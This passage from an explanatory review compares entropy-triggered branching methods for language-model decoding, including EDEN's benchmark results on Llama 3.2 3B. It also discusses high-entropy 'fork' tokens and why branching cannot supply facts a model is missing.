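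The formula also produces fewer branches than it might appear to. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and Bₘₐₓ = 5, as in the main experiments, a second branch requires an entropy of 6.8 bits. The bridge example, with 32 equally likely surnames and an entropy of 5 bits, would get only one branch. EDEN can instead calculate entropy over a shortlist of tokens, which lets it branch at much lower entropy. With a shortlist of 20, 3 bits is enough for three branches.

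In the main test, Llama 3.2 3B answered questions on mathematics, coding and science. The table shows accuracy, with the number of branches explored in brackets.

| Test | Greedy choice | Beam search, three beams | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 81.5% (1,200) | 80.5% (598) |
| MATH-500 | 27.4% | 29.2% (1,200) | 32.8% (840) |
| HumanEval (coding) | 27.0% | 28.8% (1,200) | 31.3% (965) |
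| SciBench (science) | 4.9% | 6.9% (1,200) | 7.4% (1,018) |

These results resemble those for Entropy-Gated Branching. On average, beam search beats greedy choice by 3.4 points, and EDEN beats beam search by another 1.4 while exploring 29% fewer branches. The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 7 points either side of each score, so the test can't establish that EDEN is more accurate than beam search. Evans and colleagues estimate a chance of about 77% that it is. They also acknowledge that a varying number of branches is harder to run efficiently on a graphics processor, so exploring fewer branches may not save a proportional amount of time.

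EDEN uses no verifier. It searches for the most probable text, and the proof guarantees only that it finds more probable text. This helps when the model's best overall solution starts with an unlikely token. But if the model has learned a misconception, a better search will find that misconception more reliably. Evans and colleagues also tried adding scores from a process reward model, which raised the number of solved problems from 16 to 18 out of 50, too small a gain to show much.

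### Forks in reasoning and missing facts

Several of these projects rely on a finding from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). As Wei and colleagues summarize it, about 80% of the tokens in a model's reasoning have low entropy and mostly complete a phrase or continue the current line of thought. The other 20% include words such as "thus", "however" and "how", which act as forks where the reasoning can go in different directions. These high-entropy tokens also account for a disproportionate share of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning.

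Entropy can be high at a fork even when the model isn't about to make a mistake. The model may split its probability between two methods that both lead to the right answer. The choice between "thus" and "however" isn't true or false in itself, so a hallucination detector that flagged it would raise a false alarm. Branching there can still be worthwhile, because one path may be easier to complete correctly than another.

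Sometimes the model does make an error at a fork. In an example from He and colleagues, Isaac buys 108 pens and pencils, and the number of pencils is 12 more than five times the number of pens. Llama 3.1 8B called the number of pens x and the number of pencils y, but reversed the variables when it wrote x = 5y + 12, and answered 92 pens. The entropy was high at the "x" that began this equation. With their method, the model wrote y = 5x + 12 and reached the right answer, 16.

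The question contains everything needed to correct this mistake. Branching works here because the model can produce the right equation, and a verifier can compare each equation with the wording and score the matching one higher.

Neither condition holds when the model is missing a fact. In the bridge example, 32 surnames are equally likely. Even if the designer's real name is one of them, four branches would include it only 12.5% of the time. A process reward model trained on mathematics would have no basis for choosing between four well-formed sentences with different surnames. A majority vote would pick whichever name came up most often. A verifier that searched the web might identify the right name, but the program could have done that search without branching.

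Branching also depends on the third assumption, that errors come with uncertainty. He and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is confidently wrong, their method may not branch at the step that matters.

These papers test only mathematics, finance, science and coding questions whose answers a program or another model can mark. Some of the finance and science questions require factual knowledge, but none of the papers separates reasoning errors from missing facts or counts false statements in open-ended text. Li and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work because it lacks reliable verifiers.
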